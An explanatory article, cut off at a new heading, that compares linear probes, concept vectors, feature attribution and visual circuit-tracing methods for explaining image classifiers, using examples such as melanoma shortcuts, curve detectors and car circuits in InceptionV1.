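# Linear probes and feature attribution compared with visual circuits for explaining image classifiers

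## What it means for an internal unit to drive a prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. For more than a decade the best ones have been neural networks, which learn their internal settings from labelled examples. An engineer can read every number inside such a network and still not know why it put a photograph in a particular category, because there are millions of numbers and nobody chose them one by one. To explain a prediction, researchers often try to identify the internal parts that drive it, and they have three main kinds of method. Attribution scores give each pixel or internal part a number for its effect on the output. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn to predict some property of the image from the network's internal values. Circuits are small sets of connected parts that together carry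 out a recognisable computation.

Attribution came first, in 2013, when Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman released saliency maps, which show as an image how strongly each pixel affects a category's score. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in 2016, though language researchers had been training similar classifiers since 2015. Work on vision circuits began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which described an image classifier as features joined by weights that a person can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, counts that work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

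The word "drives" has at least six meanings, and a unit can drive a prediction in one sense but not in another. Linear probes, feature attribution and visual circuits therefore mostly address different questions, though people often compare them as rival answers to the same one.

### From pixels to a score

A classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, might be given a close-up photograph of a mole with a stroke of violet ink at the edge, where a surgeon has marked the skin. If the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, the classifier has to turn 150,528 numbers into a score.

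In a convolutional network most of the work happens in convolutional layers. Each layer holds a number of filters, and a filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the result is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step known as ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). In symbols, the activation at position (i, j) is

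a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)),

where x holds the input values, w the weights and b the bias, and the sum runs over the filter's positions (u, v) and the input's colours c. A filter with positive weights on red and blue, a negative weight on green and a negative bias would give high values along the ink stroke and zero over most of the skin.

The grid of results is the filter's activation map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, also called channels. Researchers usually use "unit" to mean one channel of a convolutional network, though many papers call it a neuron. The next layer repeats the operation on these 64 channels instead of the photograph's three colours. Its filters therefore combine simple patterns into larger ones, and each of its values depends on a wider patch of the photograph. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and curves, while units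 in later layers tend to respond to things like floppy ears or wheels.

A typical network ends by averaging each map of the last convolutional layer into one number and taking a weighted sum of these averages for each category. That sum is the category's logit, its raw score before the network converts all the scores into probabilities.

Many explanation methods start from the gradient of a logit. The gradient with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel's value rose slightly and the rest of the image stayed the same. The gradient with respect to a unit is the same rate for the unit's activation. If that gradient is 0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Gradients take little compute, and the software that trains networks computes them anyway. But they only describe small changes, and no gradient passes back to the pixels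 through a value that ReLU has set to zero.

### The networks that researchers study

Most of the research uses everyday photographs from ImageNet, a public collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. Over a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so networks trained on ImageNet develop many units for dog parts. Examples in the literature on circuits often involve dogs.

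Three convolutional designs recur. VGG (2014) is a plain stack of layers with 3-by-3 filters. InceptionV1 (2014) runs filters of several sizes in parallel within each block and concatenates their output channels. Its blocks have names such as mixed4e, and "4e:55" means channel 55 of that block. ResNet (2015) adds each block's input to its output, which made it practical to train networks of 50 or more layers.

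The vision transformer (2020) instead cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. At that patch size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. The standard design adds a CLS (for "classification") token, which belongs to no patch. Layers of "attention" move information between the tokens, and the network computes its logits from the final state of the CLS token. A unit in a transformer is one hidden dimension of a layer, meaning one position in these lists of numbers.

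### Shortcuts

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a convolutional network already approved as a medical device for the European market. Using three sets of images of 130 lesions each, they found that violet surgical markings raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles as cancer. They suggest that markings may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images, which led the network to associate ink with melanoma.

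Under the same trial registration, Winkler, Sies and Fink studied scale bars, the small rulers that cameras superimpose on such photographs. The bars made no significant difference to the share of melanomas that the network detected. With four of the bars, however, the share of harmless lesions that it classified correctly fell to between 0 and 43.9 per cent.

Ink and rulers are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the classifier is meant to recognise. Ordinary testing can miss them. If the test photographs come from the same clinics, which habitually mark suspicious lesions, the shortcut works on those photographs too and accuracy looks excellent. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. Comparing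 photographs with and without ink will expose that shortcut, but only if somebody thinks to test for ink. Researchers examine a model's internals in the hope of finding shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for.

### Six meanings of "drives"

Suppose the melanoma network has a unit that is active wherever there is violet ink, and a researcher reports that this unit drives the prediction. The researcher could mean any of the claims below. The right-hand column gives the method that seems to address each claim, judging only by the method's definition.

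| Claim about the ink unit | What would make it true | Method that seems to address it |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes something relevant | Its activation reveals whether there is ink in the photograph | Linear probe |
| The output is sensitive to it | A slight change in its activation changes the melanoma logit | Attribution by gradient |
| It contributes a share of the output | A rule for dividing the logit among the units gives it a sizeable part | Attribution by division of the score |
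| The output needs it | The melanoma score collapses without it | Circuit, with a test that removes its units |
| It is enough for the output | The score survives when only this unit keeps its activation | Circuit, with a test that removes everything else |
| It passes information along a particular path | Its activation reaches the logit through certain later units and the weights between them | Circuit |

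The first claim is by far the weakest. Because the ink is in the pixels, even a sound network will probably carry some trace of it in its early layers without using it later. If every weight leading out of the ink unit were zero, a probe could still detect the ink from the unit's activation with perfect accuracy. Researchers call such information decodable. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a network encodes a property, but not, on their own, as evidence that the network uses it.

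The other claims can also be true separately, as a few toy networks show. In one, the logit rises with the ink unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the output is not sensitive to the unit, but removing the unit would lower the logit. In another, there are two identical ink units and the logit equals the larger of their activations. Removing either one changes nothing, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In a third, the logit equals the smaller of the two activations, so both units are necessary and neither is sufficient. It is hard to call each unit's share of the contribution in this last network a fact about the network. Assigning half to each seems fair, but that is a convention, and attribution methods differ partly in the conventions they adopt.

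A unit can also affect a prediction through separate paths whose effects cancel. The ink unit might raise the melanoma logit by 2 through one later unit and lower it by 2 through another. Removing the ink unit would then leave the output unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit does nothing.

To test the stronger claims, researchers have to change the network while it runs. In ablation they set a unit's activation to zero or to an average value and measure what happens to the output. In activation patching they replace the activation with the one that the same unit had on another image, for instance a photograph of the same mole without ink. Barez and colleagues turn necessity and sufficiency into scores for a set of units S:

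necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S ablated) / (normal performance)

Suppose the network normally catches 80 melanomas out of 100, catches 20 with S ablated, and catches 60 with only S left intact. S then scores 0.75 for both necessity and sufficiency. The two scores can also differ widely, as with the two identical ink units, each of which alone scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. The survey recommends comparing any such result with random sets of units of the same size, since ablating enough of almost any units will impair the network somewhat. It also warns that strict necessity and sufficiency often can't be achieved, because networks tend to have several redundant pathways for the same behaviour.

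The right-hand column of the table is only a starting point. Intervening on a direction found with a probe gives evidence about whether the classifier uses that direction, as well as whether it is present. An ablation that confirms attribution scores also gives evidence of use. A circuit that nobody has tested by intervention remains a hypothesis about a path through the network.

### Units with several meanings

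All of this assumes that a unit responds to one thing, such as ink, but units often respond to several unrelated things. Such units are called polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these have some feature in common, such as a shape that cats and cars share, and concluded that they don't, because the images that excite the unit most contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. It may be true that unit 4e:55 drives a prediction, but that doesn't tell a reader whether the network reacted to whiskers or to a radiator grille. This is a bigger problem for circuits, because the meanings multiply along each connection. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five, a single set of weights covers 25 possible connections.

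It is less certain why polysemantic units form. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a fairly pure car detector, which combines wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs. They call this superposition and see it as a way to save units, because later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a layer can represent many more features than it has units. It is still a hypothesis that superposition causes polysemantic units in general, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which such units arose even though the network had enough units to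 give every feature its own.

If a signal is spread over several units, it makes sense to study them in combination. A direction is a weighted sum of the units in one layer, and a single unit is a direction in which all the other weights are zero. Suppose that cat faces switch on units A and B, and car fronts switch on units A and C, always with an activation of 1. Unit A has the same activation for both, but the direction A + B − C has the value 2 for a cat and 0 for a car.

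Directions have their own drawbacks. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so individual units in a convolutional layer have a distinct role in the computation that an arbitrary mixture of units lacks. (The main stream of activations in a transformer has no such step, so the case for single units is weaker there.) A layer also has a limited number of units but unlimited directions, so someone has to choose a direction to examine. They usually do this by fitting it to example images, which makes the result depend on the images chosen. Even if the direction succeeds, it may not be the network's only representation of the concept, since others elsewhere in the network may serve the same function.

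Researchers disagree about how often a single unit can be understood on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote, after what they describe as thousands of hours of study, that units are typically understandable, and that when a unit isn't, some other direction is. They acknowledged that many researchers were deeply sceptical and thought apparently meaningful units had fooled people before, and they responded by examining the weights.

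## How visual circuits are traced

The weights between two units mean little to someone who doesn't know what the units respond to. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares this to reading a computer program in which variables such as is_wheel and is_car are missing their definitions. He divides the work into understanding the units and then understanding the weights that connect them, and describes these steps as "not at all easy". Researchers first did both by hand and have since automated much of the second.

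### Labelling units and reading weights by hand

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers generate an image that activates it strongly, a technique called feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) illustrates it with unit 11 of InceptionV1's mixed4a layer. The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation a with respect to every pixel of the image x. It then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation,

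x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is a small step size, and repeats this a couple of thousand times until the noise has turned into a pattern.

A single generated image may not show everything that activates the unit, so researchers can generate several together and add a term that rewards differences between them. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the images in such a batch all had fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other, which made the researchers reasonably confident that the units weren't sensitive to other patterns. Researchers also look at dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most. Olah and colleagues see the two methods as complementary. The generated image shows what causes the unit to activate, because the program added everything in it for that purpose, while the photographs show how the unit behaves in practice. In *Don't trust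 your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) question the reliability of generated images.

Once the units have labels, the researcher can read the grid of weights between a unit and one in the next layer. At each position in the grid, a positive weight means the earlier unit's activity excites the later unit, and a negative weight means it inhibits the later unit. InceptionV1 makes this slightly harder because many of its connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of that layer to get one grid. This ignores a ReLU in between, so even the weights read by hand are approximate.

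The best-known example from Olah's team is InceptionV1's car detector, unit 447 of the mixed4c layer. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the team looked for the units in the previous layer, mixed4b, with the largest weights into it. The top three were units 491, 237 and 373, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The grid of weights connecting each of these units to the car detector also shows where that part should be. The resulting circuit has four units and three grids, small enough to take in at a glance.

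The diagram is so small because it leaves out every other connection into unit 447. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies leaving those connections out, and how closely a car unit with only these three inputs would match the original. They also point out that the diagram doesn't explain how the network detects a wheel, so the same question remains one layer earlier.

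### The evidence for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues made a more thorough case for curve detectors, a family of units in the mixed3b layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They offer seven arguments, four of which concern how the units behave:

- Images generated to activate the units contain curves.
- The photographs that activate them most contain curves at the expected orientation.
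- Synthetic curves activate them only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly.
- As a researcher rotates a photograph that activates one unit, that unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next orientation takes over.

The remaining three come from the weights:

- The weights leading into a curve detector amount to a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. For example, a simpler curve unit in an earlier layer feeds it through a 5-by-5 grid whose strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve.
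- The later units that use curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the procedure, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) developed the handwritten version into an artificial network. This seems the hardest of the seven arguments to explain away, because a mistaken account of the procedure would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors, whereas people can see a pattern in a set of photographs when there is none.

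*Curve Detectors* (2020) also claims that the units have no meaningful second function, and treats their weak responses to edges and angles as a by-product of how they detect curves. Olah and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that some other, rare pattern might activate the units and that they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. The seven arguments establish what the units compute and which later units receive the result, but not whether a curve detector drives a particular prediction or how much any logit depends on it.

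### Cross-Layer Attribution

Weights are the same for every image, so they provide limited information about a particular concept. A unit with a large outgoing weight contributes nothing to recognizing cars if it is inactive whenever a car is present. Rajaram and colleagues therefore start with a concept dataset, a set of example images of the concept they want to trace, and measure how units affect one another on those images. They call this method Cross-Layer Attribution.

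For a unit m in one layer and a unit n in the next, the score is

score(m, n) = average over images of |aₘ| × ∂‖aₙ‖ / ∂aₘ,

where aₘ is the activation of m and ‖aₙ‖ is the norm of n's activation map, which condenses the map into one number by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values. The score is high if m is active on these images and n is sensitive to it.

Suppose one upstream unit has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.1, while another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2. Multiplying activation by gradient gives scores of 0.4 and 2. Ranking the units by activation alone would put the first ahead, although the second matters five times as much to the downstream unit. Ranking by gradient alone can also mislead, since a unit with a gradient of 10 but an activation of 0.01 scores only 0.1.

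If n responded linearly to m, activation times gradient would be exactly how much n's response would fall if m were set to zero. In a real network the response is nonlinear, so the product only estimates that fall. The gradient keeps its sign, so a unit that inhibits n gets a negative score and is unlikely to enter the circuit. Circuits traced this way therefore mostly show what excites a unit and leave out what suppresses it.

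The researcher chooses how many units, k, to keep in each layer, and the program proceeds as follows:

1. In the first layer, it keeps the k units with the highest total score across the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, it keeps the k units with the highest total score from the units it has just chosen in the layer before.
3. It sweeps backwards, choosing each layer's units again by their scores with the chosen units in the following layer, and then forwards again as in step 2.
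4. It repeats the sweeps until the selection stops changing.

The sweeps are important because the first guess ignores where a unit's influence goes. Suppose k is 1, and unit A scores 2.5, 2 and 1.5 with units P, Q and R in the next layer, while unit B scores 5 with P and 0 with the others. A is selected at first because its total is 6 and B's is 5, and P is then selected in the next layer. The backward sweep counts only the scores with P, so B, with 5, replaces A, with 2.5.

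To check the method, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on 100 ImageNet photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with k set to 5, over the layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The 15 units it selected included all four from the hand-found car circuit, and the other 11 also respond to cars. Each layer has several hundred units, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. It shows that the two methods agree, but not that either is right. The 11 additional units suggest that the hand-found circuit was far from complete.

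Rajaram and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its fixed circuit shape. The program returns five units per layer even where the network uses two or twenty. They define a circuit as a part of the network that builds an intermediate representation which later affects the output. By that definition, a car circuit doesn't have to account for most of any prediction.

### Pruning down to one unit

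Hamblin and colleagues start at the other end, with a single unit whose behaviour they want to preserve. Their method removes kernels, which are the grids of weights that each link one unit to one unit in the next layer. They look for a set of at most κ kernels that minimises

Σ |f(x) − f̄(x)|,

where f(x) is the unit's original activation on image x, f̄(x) is its activation after the removals, and the sum runs over a set of images. They don't allow any retraining, so whatever remains was already in the network.

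The method scores each kernel separately, because no computer could try every combination. To score a kernel, it multiplies the kernel's output by the gradient of the target unit with respect to that output, takes the absolute value, and averages over positions. It then sums each kernel's scores over 2,000 random ImageNet images and keeps the kernels with the highest totals. Because it uses absolute values, it can keep kernels that inhibit the target as well as kernels that excite it.

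In AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, 12,864 kernels lead to unit 56 of the third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues pruned them to 13, and the unit's activations on the 2,000 images remained highly correlated with the originals. The small circuit seems to respond mainly to a magenta dot in the middle right of the unit's field of view, although the unit's feature visualization suggests something far more complicated. A circuit of 13 kernels is not typical, since other units lost their original behaviour quickly as pruning went on.

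The method can also test whether a polysemantic unit has separate meanings. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many near-zero weights, one unit responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the unit's response to the terriers and once to preserve its response to the metal. Each circuit lost the other response much sooner than its own, and the two circuits shared most of their first layer but differed more in later layers. When the researchers instead split the mixed images randomly into two halves and pruned for each half, the two circuits were nearly identical. This is better evidence than the images alone that the unit has two functions, rather than responding to some hidden similarity between terriers and cylinders. They report the same result for only one other unit, which responds to monkey faces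 and written text.

A circuit of this kind explains how the network computes one unit's activation. Whether the unit matters to any category is a separate matter.

### Circuits from a single photograph

Cross-Layer Attribution merges everything its images have in common into one circuit. To separate the concepts within a single photograph, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, take the units whose activation on that photograph ranks in the top 1 per cent across a whole dataset, and trace a circuit forwards from each.

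To connect a source unit to the next layer, the method sets the unit's activation to zero and records how far the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. It ignores any unit whose activation rises, and divides each fall by the sum of the falls to get a sensitivity score. If three units fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This measures the effect directly, whereas Cross-Layer Attribution estimates it from a gradient. But the method zeroes only one unit at a time, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. It could therefore miss two source units that can substitute for each other.

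Kwon and colleagues found that some pairs of units with high sensitivity scores seemed unrelated, so they added an overlap score. They collect the images that activate each unit most, and compute the share of the source unit's top images that are also top images for the target. If 4 out of 10 match, the score is 0.4. The program keeps a connection only if a statistical rule identifies its sensitivity score as unusually large and its overlap score is above the layer's average. It then repeats the procedure from each newly connected unit until no connection passes.

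Tracing the circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard in ResNet50 gave 17 circuits, including one for sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Switching off the units in the circuits lowered the average logit by about 8.6 across four convolutional networks, compared with 2.35 when the same number of random units were switched off.

The overlap score makes the circuits easier to read but may make them less accurate. A curve unit might feed a wheel unit even if the two share few top photographs, and the filter would then drop a connection that the network uses. Kwon and colleagues warn that a strict threshold could remove valid connections. When they removed connections in order of score in the last block of ResNet50, they found that Rajaram and colleagues' gradient scores identified the important connections slightly better than their own scores did.

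### Connections in vision transformers

Vision transformers complicate tracing because a component can send information directly to any later layer. Each token carries a running total of component outputs, called the residual stream. Attention heads, and the MLP blocks that process each token separately, read from this total and add their output to it. The input to any component is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier ones, and a researcher can alter one contribution without changing the others. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of these contributions, or edges, whereas earlier work on vision defined it as a set of units.

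Vi-CD adapts an algorithm developed for language models and uses pairs of images. The second image in each pair is a copy of the first in which a program has replaced the object with plausible background, so a photograph of a zebra becomes one of the same grassland without the zebra. After the network processes both images, Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's contribution on the zebra image with its contribution on the image without the zebra. If the zebra logit hardly changes, Vi-CD permanently removes the edge from the circuit. It then tests the next edge with all earlier replacements still in place. To reduce the number of edges, Vi-CD has all the attention heads in a layer share one input.

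On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the model's edges classified images of their own category almost perfectly. The best gradient-based method needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. However, a circuit that favours "zebra" whatever the image shows could also score well on zebra photographs.

The choice of image pairs also determines what the method can find. Both images in a pair have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value in each and is left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. However, it also makes background shortcuts hard to find. If a network recognised zebras partly by the grass, for example, the zebra circuit would probably not show it.

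### Cleaner units from sparse autoencoders

All of these circuits are hard to read if their units are polysemantic, which is a particular problem in transformers. One remedy is to replace the units with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. A common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b,

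where x holds the layer's activations, W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and TopK sets all but the k largest values to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is called a feature and has its own direction in the layer. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to settle on one recognisable thing.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes circuits built from such features. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and kept whatever it failed to reconstruct as an extra error term. For a feature u and a feature d in the next layer, the importance of the connection is

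I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

where m is the category's logit minus the average logit, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose u has an activation of 5 and a median of 1, a rise of 1 in u raises d by 0.5, and a rise of 1 in d raises m by 0.2. The importance is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.4. The program selects the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, at each layer keeping those with the strongest connections to features already in the circuit.

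For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit consists of features for green up to layer 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and in layer 9 a feature that activates only for Granny Smiths. Circuits made of such features scored 94.1 per cent, averaged over circuit sizes, on a measure of how much of the network's behaviour a circuit reproduces, compared with 61.4 per cent for circuits made of ordinary units.

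The researchers also examined seven ImageNet categories in which earlier work had found shortcuts, and they found the shortcut in the circuit each time. The freight car circuit, for instance, includes a feature for graffiti. Ablating such features made the network better at telling real members of a category from images that contain only the shortcut. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy barely changed. This is encouraging, although the researchers knew in advance that each category had a shortcut to find.

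The circuit is easier to read, but it describes a substitute for the network and leaves out the attention heads and MLP blocks that do the computing. It can show that "round" and "green" come before "Granny Smith", but not how the network combines them.

### Attribution with a different target

Most automated circuit tracing is a form of attribution, though people often present circuits as an alternative to it. A common way to score a unit's effect on a prediction is to multiply its activation by the gradient of the logit. Cross-Layer Attribution multiplies the same activation by the gradient of a unit in the next layer.

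| Method | What the score explains | How it scores a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Units in the next layer | Activation × gradient |
| Hamblin and colleagues | One chosen unit | Size of activation × gradient |
| Kwon and colleagues | Units in the next layer | Fall after zeroing, with a filter for shared top images |
| Żukowska and colleagues | A category's logit | Change after swapping in the value from an image without the object |
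| Residual replacement model | A category's logit, or one feature | Difference from median × gradients |

Hamblin and colleagues' score can target any value in the network that has a gradient, so a researcher could replace the unit with the melanoma logit and get attribution scores for kernels. Researchers using the residual replacement model made the opposite change, from the logit to the activation of a curve feature. Their circuit builds curves from lines, and lines from colour contrasts, much as InceptionV1 does.

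Gradient-based circuits use the same mathematics as feature attribution, so they share its weaknesses. A circuit will miss an upstream unit if the downstream unit's response has levelled off, just as a saliency map would miss a pixel. Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy. Correcting for this raised the score of the residual replacement model's circuits from 74.2 to the 94.1 per cent reported above. If a gradient-based circuit and a set of attribution scores agree, that is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, since both could be wrong for the same reason. Unlike the scores, a circuit also shows the route by which a unit's activity reaches later units.

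### Images, computing time and human labelling

The number of images needed is rarely an obstacle. Rajaram and colleagues used 100 for cars, and as few as 25 per concept in an experiment with planted objects. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified photographs per category, each with a copy from which the object had been removed. Methods that explain a single photograph need more than that photograph, because Kwon and colleagues rank activations over a whole dataset and the residual replacement model needs a trained autoencoder for every layer. The choice of images can matter more than the number. Żukowska and colleagues cite a 2026 method, Certified Circuits, that tries to guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't alter the circuit.

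Computing time varies between methods. Hamblin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card. The residual replacement model takes a few seconds per image once the autoencoders are trained, but only because its designers averaged over the image's tokens, which made it about 200 times faster. Vi-CD has to test every edge at least once, and Żukowska and colleagues leave efficient tracing in the largest transformers to future work.

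Automation has replaced much of the search through the weights, but people still have to decide what the selected units mean. For the residual replacement model, researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in three transformers, and cross-checked one another's labels. They acknowledge that some subjectivity remains and that they may have missed subtle concepts.

In Cross-Layer Attribution, some of this work comes before the tracing, when someone chooses the concept dataset. To trace ink in the melanoma network, a researcher would already have to suspect that the network responds to it. A method that starts from a single prediction could find the ink unit without that suspicion, but someone would still have to look at the photographs that activate the unit and notice that they share a violet mark beside the mole.

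## How linear probes and concept vectors work

A probe tests for a concept that somebody has already named. To find out whether the melanoma network registers ink, a researcher labels photographs as having ink or not, runs them through the network, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the classifier does well on photographs it wasn't trained on, ink is decodable from that layer.

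### A classifier for every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes to predict the same categories as the network itself. They froze the network, so that training a probe couldn't alter it, and fitted a separate probe to each layer k:

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b),

where hₖ is the list of the layer's activations on an image, and W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. The expression in brackets gives one score per category. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts W and b to make the probability of the correct category as high as possible across the images. This is a convex problem, which means that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Differences between layers should therefore reflect their activations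 and not luck in training.

In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of ImageNet validation images. The error fell to 94 per cent after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76 per cent after the seventh, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last. It fell at every block except the eighth. Alain and Bengio found this steady decline surprising because training only pushes the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

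Each layer computes its values from earlier ones, so it can't contain any information about the photograph or its category that they lacked. Later layers arrange the information so that a weighted sum can extract more of it, which is what probe accuracy measures. A layer can also hold information that no weighted sum can extract. Suppose a label is "yes" when exactly one of two units is active, and all four combinations are equally common. The two units determine the label completely, but a linear probe can't get more than three of the four cases right.

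A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects, or even that the network learned to extract it. In a small digit classifier, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across layers that still had their random starting weights.

Low probe accuracy can help find faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes found no useful signal in the skipped half, a fault that the falling training error did not reveal.

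### One unit or a combination

A probe draws on all the units in a layer. David Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), instead labelled units one at a time, using images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, their program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marks the region above that level, and compares this region with the outlines of each concept:

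IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region),

with both counts taken over the whole set of images. IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 800, and 300 pixels are in both, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar. Two regions of equal size score 0.04 when they share less than 8 per cent of their area, so a unit labelled "wheel" may respond mostly to other things.

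Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec* (2018), used the same kind of outlined images to learn a weighted combination of units for each concept. Several units together usually encoded a concept better than the best single unit, and individual units often helped encode several concepts. This fits what Olah and colleagues reported about polysemantic units.

### Testing with concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the probe into a test of whether the network's output responds to a concept. They call the method TCAV, for "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors". To test whether stripes matter to the category "zebra", it works as follows:

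1. The researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. The network processes both sets, and the program records the activations in one layer.
3. The program trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped side, with its length set to 1.
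4. For each photograph x of a zebra, the program computes S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations and ∇h is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to them.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
6. The program repeats the process with other random images, typically 500 times, and a t-test checks whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

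The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). Then S is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.18, so this photograph counts as positive. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs are positive, the score is 0.9.

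Step 6 is necessary because any two sets of images will produce a vector. A layer often has tens of thousands of activations, so a flat surface can almost always separate a few dozen images, even if they are grouped arbitrarily. A meaningless vector should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" at first had a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" consistently ranked first.

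Some of the results were expected, such as the importance of red to fire engines. Others exposed biases in the network, including that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron". With only 30 images per concept, Kim and colleagues also found that arms mattered to the category "dumbbell", which agrees with earlier generated images of dumbbells with an arm attached.

They also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Its grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a type of aneurysm more common at grade 2, and it often graded mild cases as 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The TCAV score therefore suggested a cause for a known error, although only one expert assessed it.

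Unlike a plain probe, TCAV can distinguish a concept that is merely decodable from one to which the output is sensitive, provided that the concept vector points in the right direction. If a unit encoded ink perfectly but its outgoing weights were all zero, a probe would still detect ink from it, while the gradient of the melanoma logit with respect to that unit would be zero.

The score doesn't measure how strong the effect is. If moving towards stripes raises the zebra logit for every photograph, the score is 1 whether the rate is 0.001 or 10. In a network that ends by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every photograph. Any single concept vector at that layer therefore scores either 0 or 1, even if its effect is tiny. Kim and colleagues mention that a researcher could use the size of the derivative instead of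 its sign.

### Weights that cancel noise

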